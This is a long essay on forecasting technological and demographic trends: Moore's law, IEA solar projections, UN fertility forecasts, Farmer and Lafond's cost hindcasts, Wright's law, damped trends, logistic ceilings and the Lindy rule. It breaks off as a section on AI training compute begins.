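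What counts as a calculation has changed too. Ordinary scientific programs use numbers 32 or 64 bits long, while AI models can often use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates its H100 processor of 2022 at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second and about 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Switching from the first figure to the second multiplies the rated speed by about 30, or almost five doublings, with no change to the chip. The shorter numbers are useful for AI, but they don't speed up a program that needs longer ones.

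Moore's law has shifted in similar ways. The 1965 forecast was about the cheapest components, but by 1975 Moore was charting the most complex chips. According to Mack, the industry named its generations after the capacity of memory chips until the early 1990s, then after the size of the smallest features. In 2015 Mack expected transistors to stop getting cheaper, but he thought the law would continue as a trend of combining different functions, such as sensors, on one chip. Each change had sensible reasons, but if people can choose a new quantity whenever the old one slows, no evidence can count against the law.

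A fairer test uses a number that someone fixed in advance. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. A graphics card that sold for about $1,000 in 2019 could do about 13 trillion 32-bit operations a second, roughly 1/1,500 of that figure. Measured in 8-bit operations, it was still about 100 times too slow. Computing became much cheaper over those twenty years, but the forecast was six to eleven doublings too high.

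### Moore's curse

In *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil warned that progress in chips had given people false expectations about everything else. Average American corn yields have risen 2% a year since 1950. Efficiency rose about 1.5% a year for steam turbines over the 20th century, 2.6% a year for indoor lighting between 1881 and 2014, and 2.5% a year for the fuel use of new American cars between 1973 and 2014. The energy needed to make a ton of steel fell 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Intercontinental travel speeds rose faster, by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, but have hardly changed since.

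After fifty years, a quantity that improves 2% a year is 2.7 times as good, while one that doubles every two years is 33 million times as good.

Chips could improve so much because a transistor needs very little material to represent a 0 or a 1, and early ones used far more than necessary. Cars and crops have less room to improve, because a car must carry people whose size doesn't change and a field of corn receives a limited amount of sunlight. Smil therefore objected to using the doubling of transistor density as a guide to how fast the world could replace fossil fuels. However, his rates of improvement are averages over long periods, so they would not show that a technology had recently begun to improve much faster. He acknowledged that progress in electronics had also made solar cells cheaper.

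From 1959, the number of components on a chip doubled every year. Moore forecast in 1965 that this would continue for ten years, and the pace slowed to a doubling every two years in the mid-1970s, when designers ran out of empty silicon to fill. The two-year doubling continues only if a package of several pieces of silicon counts as one chip. Cost per transistor began to fall more slowly in the decade before 2015, and growth in transistor density slowed sharply around 2020. Transistors had become cheaper because manufacturers could print finer patterns without paying more per unit area of silicon, which they could no longer do.

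## Solar power and birth rates, where a slowdown was forecast too soon

Solar panels spread far faster than anything on Smil's list of slow improvers, yet the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly projected that yearly installations were about to level off. United Nations demographers similarly predicted too soon that the fall in birth rates would slow. Astral Codex Ten cites both as examples of trends that forecasters expected to flatten too early.

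### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections in the agency's yearly World Energy Outlook against actual additions. The actual additions climb steeply, while the projections from almost every year are nearly flat. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the new data, then projected constant yearly installations from there. Hoekstra, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), wrote that every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

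The chart is the NERC fan upside down. American utilities kept projecting growth that had ended, and the IEA kept ending growth that continued.

The table gives four of its projections, in gigawatts (GW) of new capacity. The first comes from RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015), the second from ScienceAlert and the third from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

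| Projection | What the IEA projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 edition, all renewables | 144 GW a year until 2040 | About 800 GW in 2025 |
| Early 2016, solar | 50 GW in 2016, levelling off and declining from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 edition, solar | A steady decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025 |
| 2023 edition, solar | 500 GW a year by 2030 | 595 GW in 2024 |

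Level additions may sound like a neutral assumption, but they imply a sharp slowdown. If capacity $K$ grows exponentially at rate $g$, yearly additions are $gK$ and grow at the same rate. If additions stay at a constant $A$ instead, the growth rate after $t$ years is only

$$\frac{A}{K_0 + At}$$

The world had about 230 GW of solar at the end of 2015. If it had added a constant 50 GW a year, annual growth would have fallen from 22% to 7% within a decade, and the total would have reached 730 GW at the end of 2025. The actual total passed 3,000 GW a few weeks later, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026).

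Solar supplied little more than 1% of the world's electricity in 2016. If that year had been the inflection point of a logistic curve, the ceiling would have been twice that share, or less than 3%. The IEA didn't use a logistic curve, but its projection still required a reason for solar to stall at such a small share. By 2025 the share was over 8%, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

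### The agency's defence

Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, says its scenarios are not forecasts. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* explains that one scenario covers existing policies and another adds those governments have announced but not yet carried out. On this view, a flat line shows what would happen if governments did only what they had promised, and it isn't wrong merely because they later did more. Jevons and von Foerster could have defended their projections in the same way.

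Governments did do more. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, reports that the agency linked that revision to new policies, many of them responses to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the agency was revising its annual renewables report, which is an explicit forecast, so its actual predictions had also been far too low.

Cautious policy assumptions don't fully explain the low solar forecasts. A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that even the scenarios with the most ambitious policies vastly underestimated renewables, especially solar. The projections of total energy demand, which assumed the same policies, were largely accurate.

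Sales could also grow without any change in policy, because panels kept getting cheaper and more people would find them worth buying. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA's description of its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function". A model that did this would have included those extra buyers. The constant-policy defence therefore explains only part of the error, probably less than half.

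### Solar additions in 2026

Yearly solar additions have now fallen. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the IEA's latest figures as 634 GW in 2025 and 547 GW in 2026, a drop of 14%. The IEA's first estimate for 2025 was lower, at 605 GW. The trade association SolarPower Europe has a higher figure of 664 GW for 2025 and expected 612 GW for 2026.

China accounts for most of the decline. It installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that Chinese installations fell 55% in the first nine months of 2026, after the government replaced fixed prices for solar power with compulsory auctions. The 55% figure exaggerates the fall, because developers had rushed to finish projects in early 2025 before the rules changed.

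A fall in solar installations has been a false alarm before. The research firm GlobalData, in pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), says annual installations last fell in 2018. China cut its subsidies that year, and growth soon resumed. GlobalData again blames policy changes in a few large markets for the expected decline and sees nothing wrong with solar's fundamentals.

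This time, however, some of the evidence for a slowdown comes from power grids. The research company BloombergNEF thinks several large markets are nearing saturation, with solar plants having to switch off for more hours and getting lower prices for the power they sell. According to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026), China turned away enough clean power in the first half of 2026 to supply Mexico for a year. Additions had also been growing more slowly before they fell, by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

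The IEA now expects about 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That averages 600 GW a year, so the agency is again projecting nearly flat annual additions. BloombergNEF expects a similar 658 GW in 2030, while SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW. If additions do level off this time, the early 2016 projection was right to expect a plateau but placed it ten years too soon and at a twelfth of the level.

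BloombergNEF recently made the opposite error and forecast too high. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that the company cut its forecast for 2026 from 753 GW in early 2025 to 649 GW that December and 584 GW in October 2026. It has since cut the forecast to 556 GW, so its first figure was 35% above its latest.

Solar power would keep growing even if annual additions fell and stayed lower. Adding 547 GW in a year still increases the world's solar capacity by nearly a fifth.

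### How the UN projects birth rates

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at the current birth rate for each age. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady in the long run. Fertility can't go below zero, so it must stop falling eventually, but it is hard to predict when and at what level.

The UN runs a statistical model thousands of times for each country. Its central projection is the mean of those runs, as the UN Population Division's *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) explains. While a country's fertility is still falling from a high level, the model has the decline slow down as the rate gets low, because that is what happened in countries that went first. Once fertility has settled at a low level, the model treats it as fluctuating around a long-run average $\mu$:

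$$f_{t+1} - \mu = \rho\,(f_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the fertility rate in period $t$, $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. A country below $\mu$ should therefore start to recover at once. The expected rise in the next period is $(1-\rho)(\mu - f_t)$, which is larger the further fertility has fallen. Suppose that $\mu$ is 1.3 and the gap halves every twenty years. A country at 1.1 should gain about 0.007 children per woman in a year, and a country at 0.7 about 0.02. Bad news makes the projected recovery steeper. (The UN estimates $\mu$ from data, so it does come down as more countries report very low rates, but slowly.)

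Forecasters had decent reasons to expect a recovery. When women put off having children, the yearly birth rate drops even if they end up with as many as their mothers did, and it rises again when the postponement stops. Figures in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) show part of this pattern in South Korea. Between 2020 and 2025, births per 1,000 women aged 35 to 39 rose from 42.3 to 52.1, which added about 0.05 children to the total fertility rate. But falling birth rates among women aged 25 to 34 reduced it by nearly 0.08, so later births made up for only part of the loss.

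### South Korea, Colombia and Thailand

In 2019, when South Korean fertility was about 1.1 children per woman, the UN revised its population forecasts. A recovery in fertility "keeps failing to happen in some places", according to The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts*, so the UN's demographers no longer expected an early one and forecast that fertility in South Korea, Italy and Japan would stay very low for years. Even that was too optimistic for South Korea, where fertility fell to 0.72 in 2023. Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026) reports that the UN's 2024 revision started from the new low and again assumed a rebound. Between the two revisions, the country's projected population for 2100 fell from 30 million to 22 million.

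Some figures in the UN's latest revision, from 2024, are already much too high. It put fertility in 2025 at about 1.6 in Colombia, 1.2 in Thailand and 1.9 in Mexico. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives 1.01, 0.87 and 1.51, citing a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. Late registration may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely that a third of Colombia's births were registered late.

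Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility in the average country had fallen by 0.062 births per woman a year since 1950, with no clear sign of levelling off. That decline can't be extrapolated for long, because at that rate Thailand's fertility would reach zero in 14 years.

South Korea's fertility decline may finally have ended. The fertility rate rose to 0.75 children per woman in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range* (2026) puts it at 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. Births in the first nine months of that year rose 14.3%, the fastest growth since records began in 1981. Officials partly credit a large generation now in its early thirties, according to *Korea's birthrate increases for 16th consecutive month in October* (Nam, 2025). The size of that generation helps explain the number of births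 but not the rise in fertility, which is a rate per woman.

South Korea's national statistics office predicted the recovery in the fertility rate too late, after years in which forecasters had predicted one too soon. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* gives the office's long-run projection as a rise from 0.78 in 2022 to 1.08 in 2072. The office expected the rate to reach a low of 0.65 in 2025, but by then it had already recovered to 0.80.

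### Knowing where a trend should settle, but not when

The IEA's modellers and the UN's demographers both expected trends to settle at a normal level. For the UN, this was a fertility rate somewhat closer to replacement, and for the IEA, it was roughly the number of solar panels installed the previous year. Both ideas were reasonable, because annual solar installations and birth rates have to level off eventually. But knowing that a trend must level off doesn't tell forecasters when it will, and both models in effect assumed that the change would start immediately.

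Suppose a trend has a 5% chance of breaking in any given year. Someone who predicts a break every year will be wrong 19 times out of 20 and will wait twenty years, on average, to be right. By then the level may be far from the one in the first prediction. Each new edition also made the previous failure easy to miss, because it started from the latest data and looked reasonable on its own. The pattern is obvious only in a chart that keeps the earlier forecasts, like Hoekstra's.

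There was evidence about timing in both cases. South Korean marriages began rising in early 2024, a few months before births did, and most Korean couples marry before having children. Marriages dipped slightly in the third quarter of 2026, which officials attribute to couples waiting for a subsidy that starts in 2027. For solar, the frequency with which grid operators reject its power and the low price of that power at midday are useful signs. Both were minor problems in most countries in 2016 and are serious now.

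*Long-term population projections* (2024) finds that the eventual size of the world's population depends on when fertility starts to return to replacement. At 0.9 children per woman, each generation is about 43% as large as the one before. A country that recovers one generation sooner therefore ends up with 2.3 times as many people, even if fertility settles at the same level.

### The cost of being early and of being late

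When forecasters recognize too late that a trend has broken, people are left with things they can't use, as the cancelled American reactors showed. This is now happening to solar manufacturers, which built factories expecting the market to keep expanding. The IEA estimates that more than 90% of Chinese manufacturers are losing money and that over 70 have gone bankrupt since 2024.

The harm from calling a break too early is harder to see, because it is largely in what nobody built. Francesco La Camera, who heads the International Renewable Energy Agency, told Reuters that the main reason for the weak figures in 2026 was that grids had not kept pace with generation. Power lines can take a decade to plan and build, so work on the lines missing today should have started around 2016, when the IEA was projecting 50 GW a year. Those projections gave planners little reason to hurry, but nobody can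 show that they caused the shortage, since local opposition and slow permits also delay power lines.

An error in a birth-rate forecast affects government budgets slowly. If pension plans assume a recovery in fertility that doesn't come, the shortage of workers won't appear for about twenty years. This leaves governments time to raise contributions, but they may also put it off. The error affects maternity wards and nurseries immediately, whether the forecast was too high or too low.

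A planner can weigh the two errors against each other. If each unit of shortage costs $c_s$ and each unit of surplus costs $c_o$, the cheapest capacity to build is the one that has a probability of

$$\frac{c_s}{c_s + c_o}$$

of being enough. When a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, that means building enough to meet demand with 75% probability, which is more than the middle forecast. The calculation requires a range of outcomes with probabilities attached. The UN publishes such ranges and asks readers to use them, although they are only as good as the model's assumption about recovery. The IEA's scenarios come without probabilities, so a grid company has to supply its own.

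The IEA has projected flat solar additions since 2002, but they kept rising until 2025. They fell in 2026 because China stopped guaranteeing the price of solar power. It will take several more years of data to tell whether the trend has broken. South Korean fertility has been below replacement since 1983. The UN expected it to stop falling in 2019, but it fell until 2023 and began to rise only after more couples married.

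## How well extrapolation performs when tested

The IEA would have forecast solar installations more accurately if it had extended the trend instead of flattening it, but American utilities in the 1970s were wrong to extend theirs. To find out which approach generally works better, forecasters can run hindcasts on many trends, making forecasts as if from various past dates and comparing each with what happened next. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer.

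### Costs as a random walk

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of what one unit of a technology costs in year $t$, after inflation. Farmer and Lafond assume that

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

A random walk and a straight line fitted to the data give different forecasts after a shock. If a shortage of silver makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, a forecaster who fits a line expects the price to drop back to that line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest price gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

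To make a forecast, they took the average yearly change over the last $m$ years and extended it. (This average depends only on the first and last prices, because everything in between cancels.) The variance of the error $t$ years ahead is then

$$K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The $t$ term comes from future shocks, which add $K^2$ to the variance each year. The $t^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average over $m$ years, so its variance is $K^2/m$. The forecast error it causes grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, so the variance of that error grows with the square. The two terms are equal when $t = m$, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, most of its variance comes from error in the slope.

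With $m = 5$ and $t = 10$, the formula gives an error variance of $10 + 100/5 = 30$ times the yearly variance, so a typical error is $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times a typical yearly shock. Solar panel prices had yearly shocks of about 15%, so a typical error ten years ahead would be $5.5 \times 0.15 \approx 0.82$ on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fitting the slope to 33 years of data instead of five reduces the variance multiple from 30 to 13 and the typical error to a factor of 1.7.

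Real shocks also tend to be followed by shocks in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond modeled this by adding 63% of each year's shock to the next year's. That raises the 30 to about 51, and the typical error for solar panels from a factor of 2.3 to 2.9.

### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they took the first six years of prices, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year for up to twenty years. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. They divided each error by the size of that technology's shocks so that they could pool the errors for DNA sequencing, which got cheaper by more than half every year, with those for milk, which got cheaper by 2% a year.

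The errors grew with time as the formula predicts. If each year's shock is assumed to be independent, the formula gives squared errors about half their actual size. With the 63% spillover, it matches them for nearly every forecast length from one to twenty years. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest record length that enough of the data could be used to test. One would expect this if technologies improve at fairly stable rates.

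This is a good result for such a simple method, but Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% spillover because it matched the forecast errors. When they estimated the spillover from the individual price records, it averaged about 25%, which their tests rejected as too low. Something else was therefore making the forecasts worse. A change in a technology's rate of improvement would have this effect, since it makes the forecasts for all later years wrong in the same direction, so the 63% may partly reflect trend breaks.

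Beyond about eleven years, costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast. The bias was small, and few of the records were long enough to show it.

Technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. Across the 53 technologies, yearly shocks were roughly two percentage points plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A planner who relies on a fast trend can therefore expect more progress but also a wider range of outcomes.

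Tsai and colleagues describe a similar test of Moore's law by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014. Every count from then to 2018 fell within the forecast range, but those four years covered only two doublings.

### The solar forecast

A solar panel cost $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. For 2026, their formula gives a middle forecast of $0.22 and a 95% chance of a price between $0.04 and $1.25.

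pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) gives a Chinese export price of $0.106 per watt in November 2026. PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026) puts the cheapest type in Europe at about $0.128. In 2013 dollars these are roughly $0.08 and $0.09. The forecast was right that prices would fall a long way, but its middle value was about two and a half times too high. Prices fell by about 16% a year. The outcome is well inside the 95% range, which is not saying much when the top of the range is thirty times the bottom.

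The low price of panels may overstate how much the technology has improved. Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) reports that panels sell for close to most manufacturers' cash cost of production because factories are making more than buyers want. But even if prices rose by half, they would still be only about half the middle forecast.

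There are also signs that the fall in solar module prices has paused. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) quotes a large manufacturer who doubted that prices could return to their late-2024 level of around $0.10 per watt while silver stayed so expensive. Silver had little effect on the price of a panel when panels cost several dollars per watt.

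Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. One reason is probably that a market share cannot exceed 100%, whereas a price can halve many times before it reaches the cost of raw materials.

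### Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's method ties progress to the calendar, as Moore's law does. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright tied it to experience instead. In 1936 he observed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. If $x$ is the logarithm of cumulative production, Wright's law is

$$y = y_0 + \omega x$$

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates $\omega$ at −0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of the number ever made therefore cuts the price by 23% ($2^{-0.38} \approx 0.77$).

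Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The choice of technology affected the forecast error about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

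The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. If cost changes at a steady rate $\mu$ and cumulative production grows at a steady rate $r$, then Wright's law holds automatically, with

$$\omega = \frac{\mu}{r}$$

For solar panels, $\mu$ was −0.121 and $r$ was 0.318, and dividing $\mu$ by $r$ gives −0.38 again. Cumulative production nearly always grows smoothly, even when yearly production fluctuates, because one good or bad year makes little difference to the total. Lafond and colleagues based their Wright's law forecasts on the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster has, but these forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

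The two laws give different predictions when production stops growing at its old rate, as may now be happening with solar. Under the IEA's forecast, total solar capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.2 over the six years from 2026 to 2031. If we use installations as a measure of production, Wright's law predicts that panels will get 26% cheaper over that period. Moore's law, at the rate Lafond and colleagues estimated, predicts that they will get 52% cheaper.

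Governments like Wright's law because it suggests that they can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, but the data don't establish this. Falling prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same pattern, and Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has shown which way the causation runs. It is also unclear whose production should count. *The structure of technological learning* finds that forecasts for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, differ considerably depending on whether manufacturers are assumed to learn from every electrolyser in the world or only from those of their own type or region. This is true even when the forecasts assume the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production.

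Still, both laws have made better forecasts than experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges. Nearly every forecast of either kind was too pessimistic, whereas Farmer and Lafond found a small optimistic bias in their long forecasts. The study attributes the pessimism to government policies and market changes that reshaped the whole energy sector.

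Experts seem to be more useful when they are asked to describe a technology's characteristics. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much it had to be customized for each customer, then looked up how fast technologies of that kind had become cheaper. The resulting ranges overlapped by 83% to 100% with the actual costs of wind and solar power. The experts chose the reference class and the numbers came from the historical record, which is close to what Flyvbjerg recommends.

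### What the hindcasts leave out

Farmer and Lafond's model has no term for a trend break. They argue that the errors they measured already include the effects of breaks, because their data contain several. This is fair for the data they used, but they chose the data in a way that excluded some of the worst cases.

In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?", Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. They based this choice on each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission forecast a thousand reactors, so it would almost certainly have counted nuclear power as an improving technology.

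Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of these records come from a 1972 book, so they stop just before the oil embargo that changed the price of energy and of many chemicals' raw materials. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a strong sample bias because the records come from earlier studies of experience curves. Researchers tend to write such studies about technologies that stayed in production and kept getting cheaper.

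The hindcasts also deal almost entirely with costs, while airspeed and clock speed measure performance. Farmer and Lafond's formula can still show roughly how surprising a break in a performance trend would be. A forecaster in 2004 might have extended ten years of clock speeds that doubled every two years, assuming shocks typical of a technology improving that fast. The forecast for 2024 would have been about a thousandfold rise, with a two-standard-error range of 3-fold to 370,000-fold. The actual rise of 63% lies just below that range. The range nearly includes a complete stall, but it is too wide to be useful for designing a computer.

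### Damped trends

A forecaster can also assume in advance that the trend will fade. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a method in which each year's expected change is a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the one before. If the latest yearly change is $b$, the forecast $h$ years ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b$$

With $\phi = 0.9$, the bracket approaches $0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 9$ as the forecast horizon grows. Total future change therefore approaches nine years' worth at the current pace, with nearly six years' worth occurring in the first ten years.

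The evidence for damping comes mainly from a series of competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982, in which contestants forecast the latest part of thousands of data series without having seen it. Damped trends have done well in them for such a simple method. In the 2018 competition, damping lowered the error score of an ordinary trend forecast by about 7% across 100,000 series. The winner, a hybrid of a similar method and a neural network, had an error score about 10% lower than the damped forecast's.

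Damping helps because the latest slope is partly noise and because slopes change. But most of the series in these competitions are economic and business data, and contestants forecast the yearly series only six years ahead. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether damping works over the twenty or thirty years that matter for a power grid.

Damping works well for American electricity use but poorly for transistor counts. In 1973, a forecaster using $\phi = 0.9$ would have predicted that electricity use would grow 1.8-fold by 2000. The doubling rule gave 6.2-fold, and actual growth was about 2-fold. For transistors, starting from the Pentium 4's 42 million in 2000, the same damping gives about 780 million by 2026, but Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion.

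The forecaster of 1973 would also have had little reason to choose $\phi = 0.9$. Software usually picks the value that would have worked best in the past, up to a limit of about 0.98, and fifty years of steady growth would have pushed the value close to that limit. With $\phi = 0.98$, the forecast for 2000 is 4-fold growth, twice the true figure.

### Why logistic fits fail early

Damping flattens every trend by the same rule. Fitting a logistic curve instead uses each trend's own data to estimate its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rarely works until growth has begun to slow.

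On a logistic curve the growth rate is $g = r(1 - N/K)$, where $K$ is now the ceiling, so

$$K = \frac{N}{1 - g/r}$$

Suppose that growth began at 7% a year and is now measured at 6.5%. The formula puts the ceiling at 14 times the current level. If the true growth rate is 6.8%, the ceiling is 35 times the current level, and if it is 6.2%, the ceiling is about nine times. Few statistics on a new technology are accurate to within 0.3 percentage points. Once growth has fallen to 3.5%, at the inflection point, the same error changes the estimate only within a range of 1.8 to 2.2 times the current level.

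In logistic growth, early data are informative about the initial growth rate but reveal little about the ceiling. After the inflection point, new data reveal more about the ceiling and little about the initial growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic, fitting a new logistic curve as each day's cases came in. Until the real inflection point, each fit placed it close to the current day, wrongly implying that new cases were about to peak.

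Covid-19 forecasters made this mistake with real cases. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a peak that October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. Just over a year later, the count was at least ten times that total.

All this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a quantity that grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Even perfect data from before that point can't reveal the ceiling, because until then the curve is the same whatever the ceiling is. Something similar can happen when a technology spreads from enthusiasts to everyone else. Early sales reflect only how enthusiasts behave, but a logistic curve fitted to them will still give a precise-looking ceiling.

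The remedy is to learn the ceiling, or at least the mechanism, from a source other than the curve. Hubbert did this when he took his total for American oil from geologists instead of from the production curve. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the initial growth rate. They drew five noisy points from the lower half of a curve whose ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the individual estimates were more scattered when the growth rate was known. The method also assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a range whose average is the right answer before any data are used.

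For a forecaster who has only the curve, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a minimum, unless there is reason to think growth meets resistance very early. They note that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. A forecaster with no idea of the ceiling's scale would guess the same, and the same reasoning gives a rule for how long a trend will last.

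### The Lindy rule

Astral Codex Ten used the Lindy rule to guess from the age of AI scaling how much longer it would last. The rule is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long one another's careers would last.

The usual derivation starts from a Pareto distribution, in which a few members are enormously larger than the rest. With an exponent of 1, the chance that a trend lasts longer than $t$ years is

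$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t}$$

where $t_0$ is the shortest possible life. Half of all trends last more than $2t_0$, and one in a hundred lasts more than $100t_0$. For a trend that has already reached age $a$, the chance of surviving $x$ more years is

$$P(T > a + x \mid T > a) = \frac{t_0/(a+x)}{t_0/a} = \frac{a}{a+x}$$

The shortest life cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. Setting the result to one half gives $x = a$, which means that the median remaining life equals the current age. The mean remaining life is the sum of these chances over all future years,

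$$\int_0^\infty \frac{a}{a+x}\,dx = \infty$$

because a few trends last so long that they outweigh all the others.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula in 1993 from the assumption Astral Codex Ten uses, that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. A trend that has lasted $a$ years has more than $x$ years left when the fraction of its life that has passed is below $a/(a+x)$. If every fraction is equally likely, the probability of this is also $a/(a+x)$.

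A trend's expected remaining life depends considerably on the exponent. With an exponent of 2, long lives are rarer, and the median remaining life is only 41% of the current age. If trends instead had the same chance of breaking every year, a trend's age would not help predict how much longer it will last.

The Lindy rule is also a form of damping. If a trend goes flat when it breaks, the average yearly change expected $x$ years from now is $a/(a+x)$ of today's, so a forecaster should damp young trends heavily and old ones lightly. Over the next $h$ years the expected change is

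$$a \ln\left(1 + \frac{h}{a}\right)$$

years' worth at the current pace. For the next twenty years, this gives 11 years' worth for a ten-year-old trend and 17 for a fifty-year-old one. In 1973 the growth of American electricity use was 53 years old. The rule would have predicted 22 of the next 27 years' growth, or a 4.4-fold rise by 2000. That is better than the utilities' doubling rule but still more than twice the true figure.

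The estimated chance that a trend will break depends on when it began, which is often a matter of judgment. Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar starts in 1890, which makes the trend 136 years old and gives it a 7% chance of breaking in the next ten years. Dating the trend from 1975, when Moore announced the two-year doubling, is also defensible and raises the chance to 16%.

A trend's age can also be useless for predicting how long it will last, if people only notice trends that have reached a certain age. Suppose nobody pays attention to a trend until it has lasted ten years, and everybody then asks how long it will continue. Every trend they ask about is ten years old, whether it will last another two years or another two hundred.

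Finally, the Lindy rule ignores everything people know about something except its age. The physicist Carlton Caves pointed out that it would give a ten-year-old dog an even chance of living to twenty. Growth trends are more like dogs than comedians' careers in this respect, because each doubling brings them closer to whatever limit they have. In 1965 the airspeed record had been doubling every eleven years for two decades. The rule would have given that trend more than one chance in three of continuing until 1999, when the record would have passed orbital velocity.

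## Computing power used to train AI models

In May 2018, researchers at OpenAI measured the growth rate of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The trend they found was less than six years old and had probably ended before they published it, although the Lindy rule implied an even chance that it would last until about 2024.

### Tenfold growth every year

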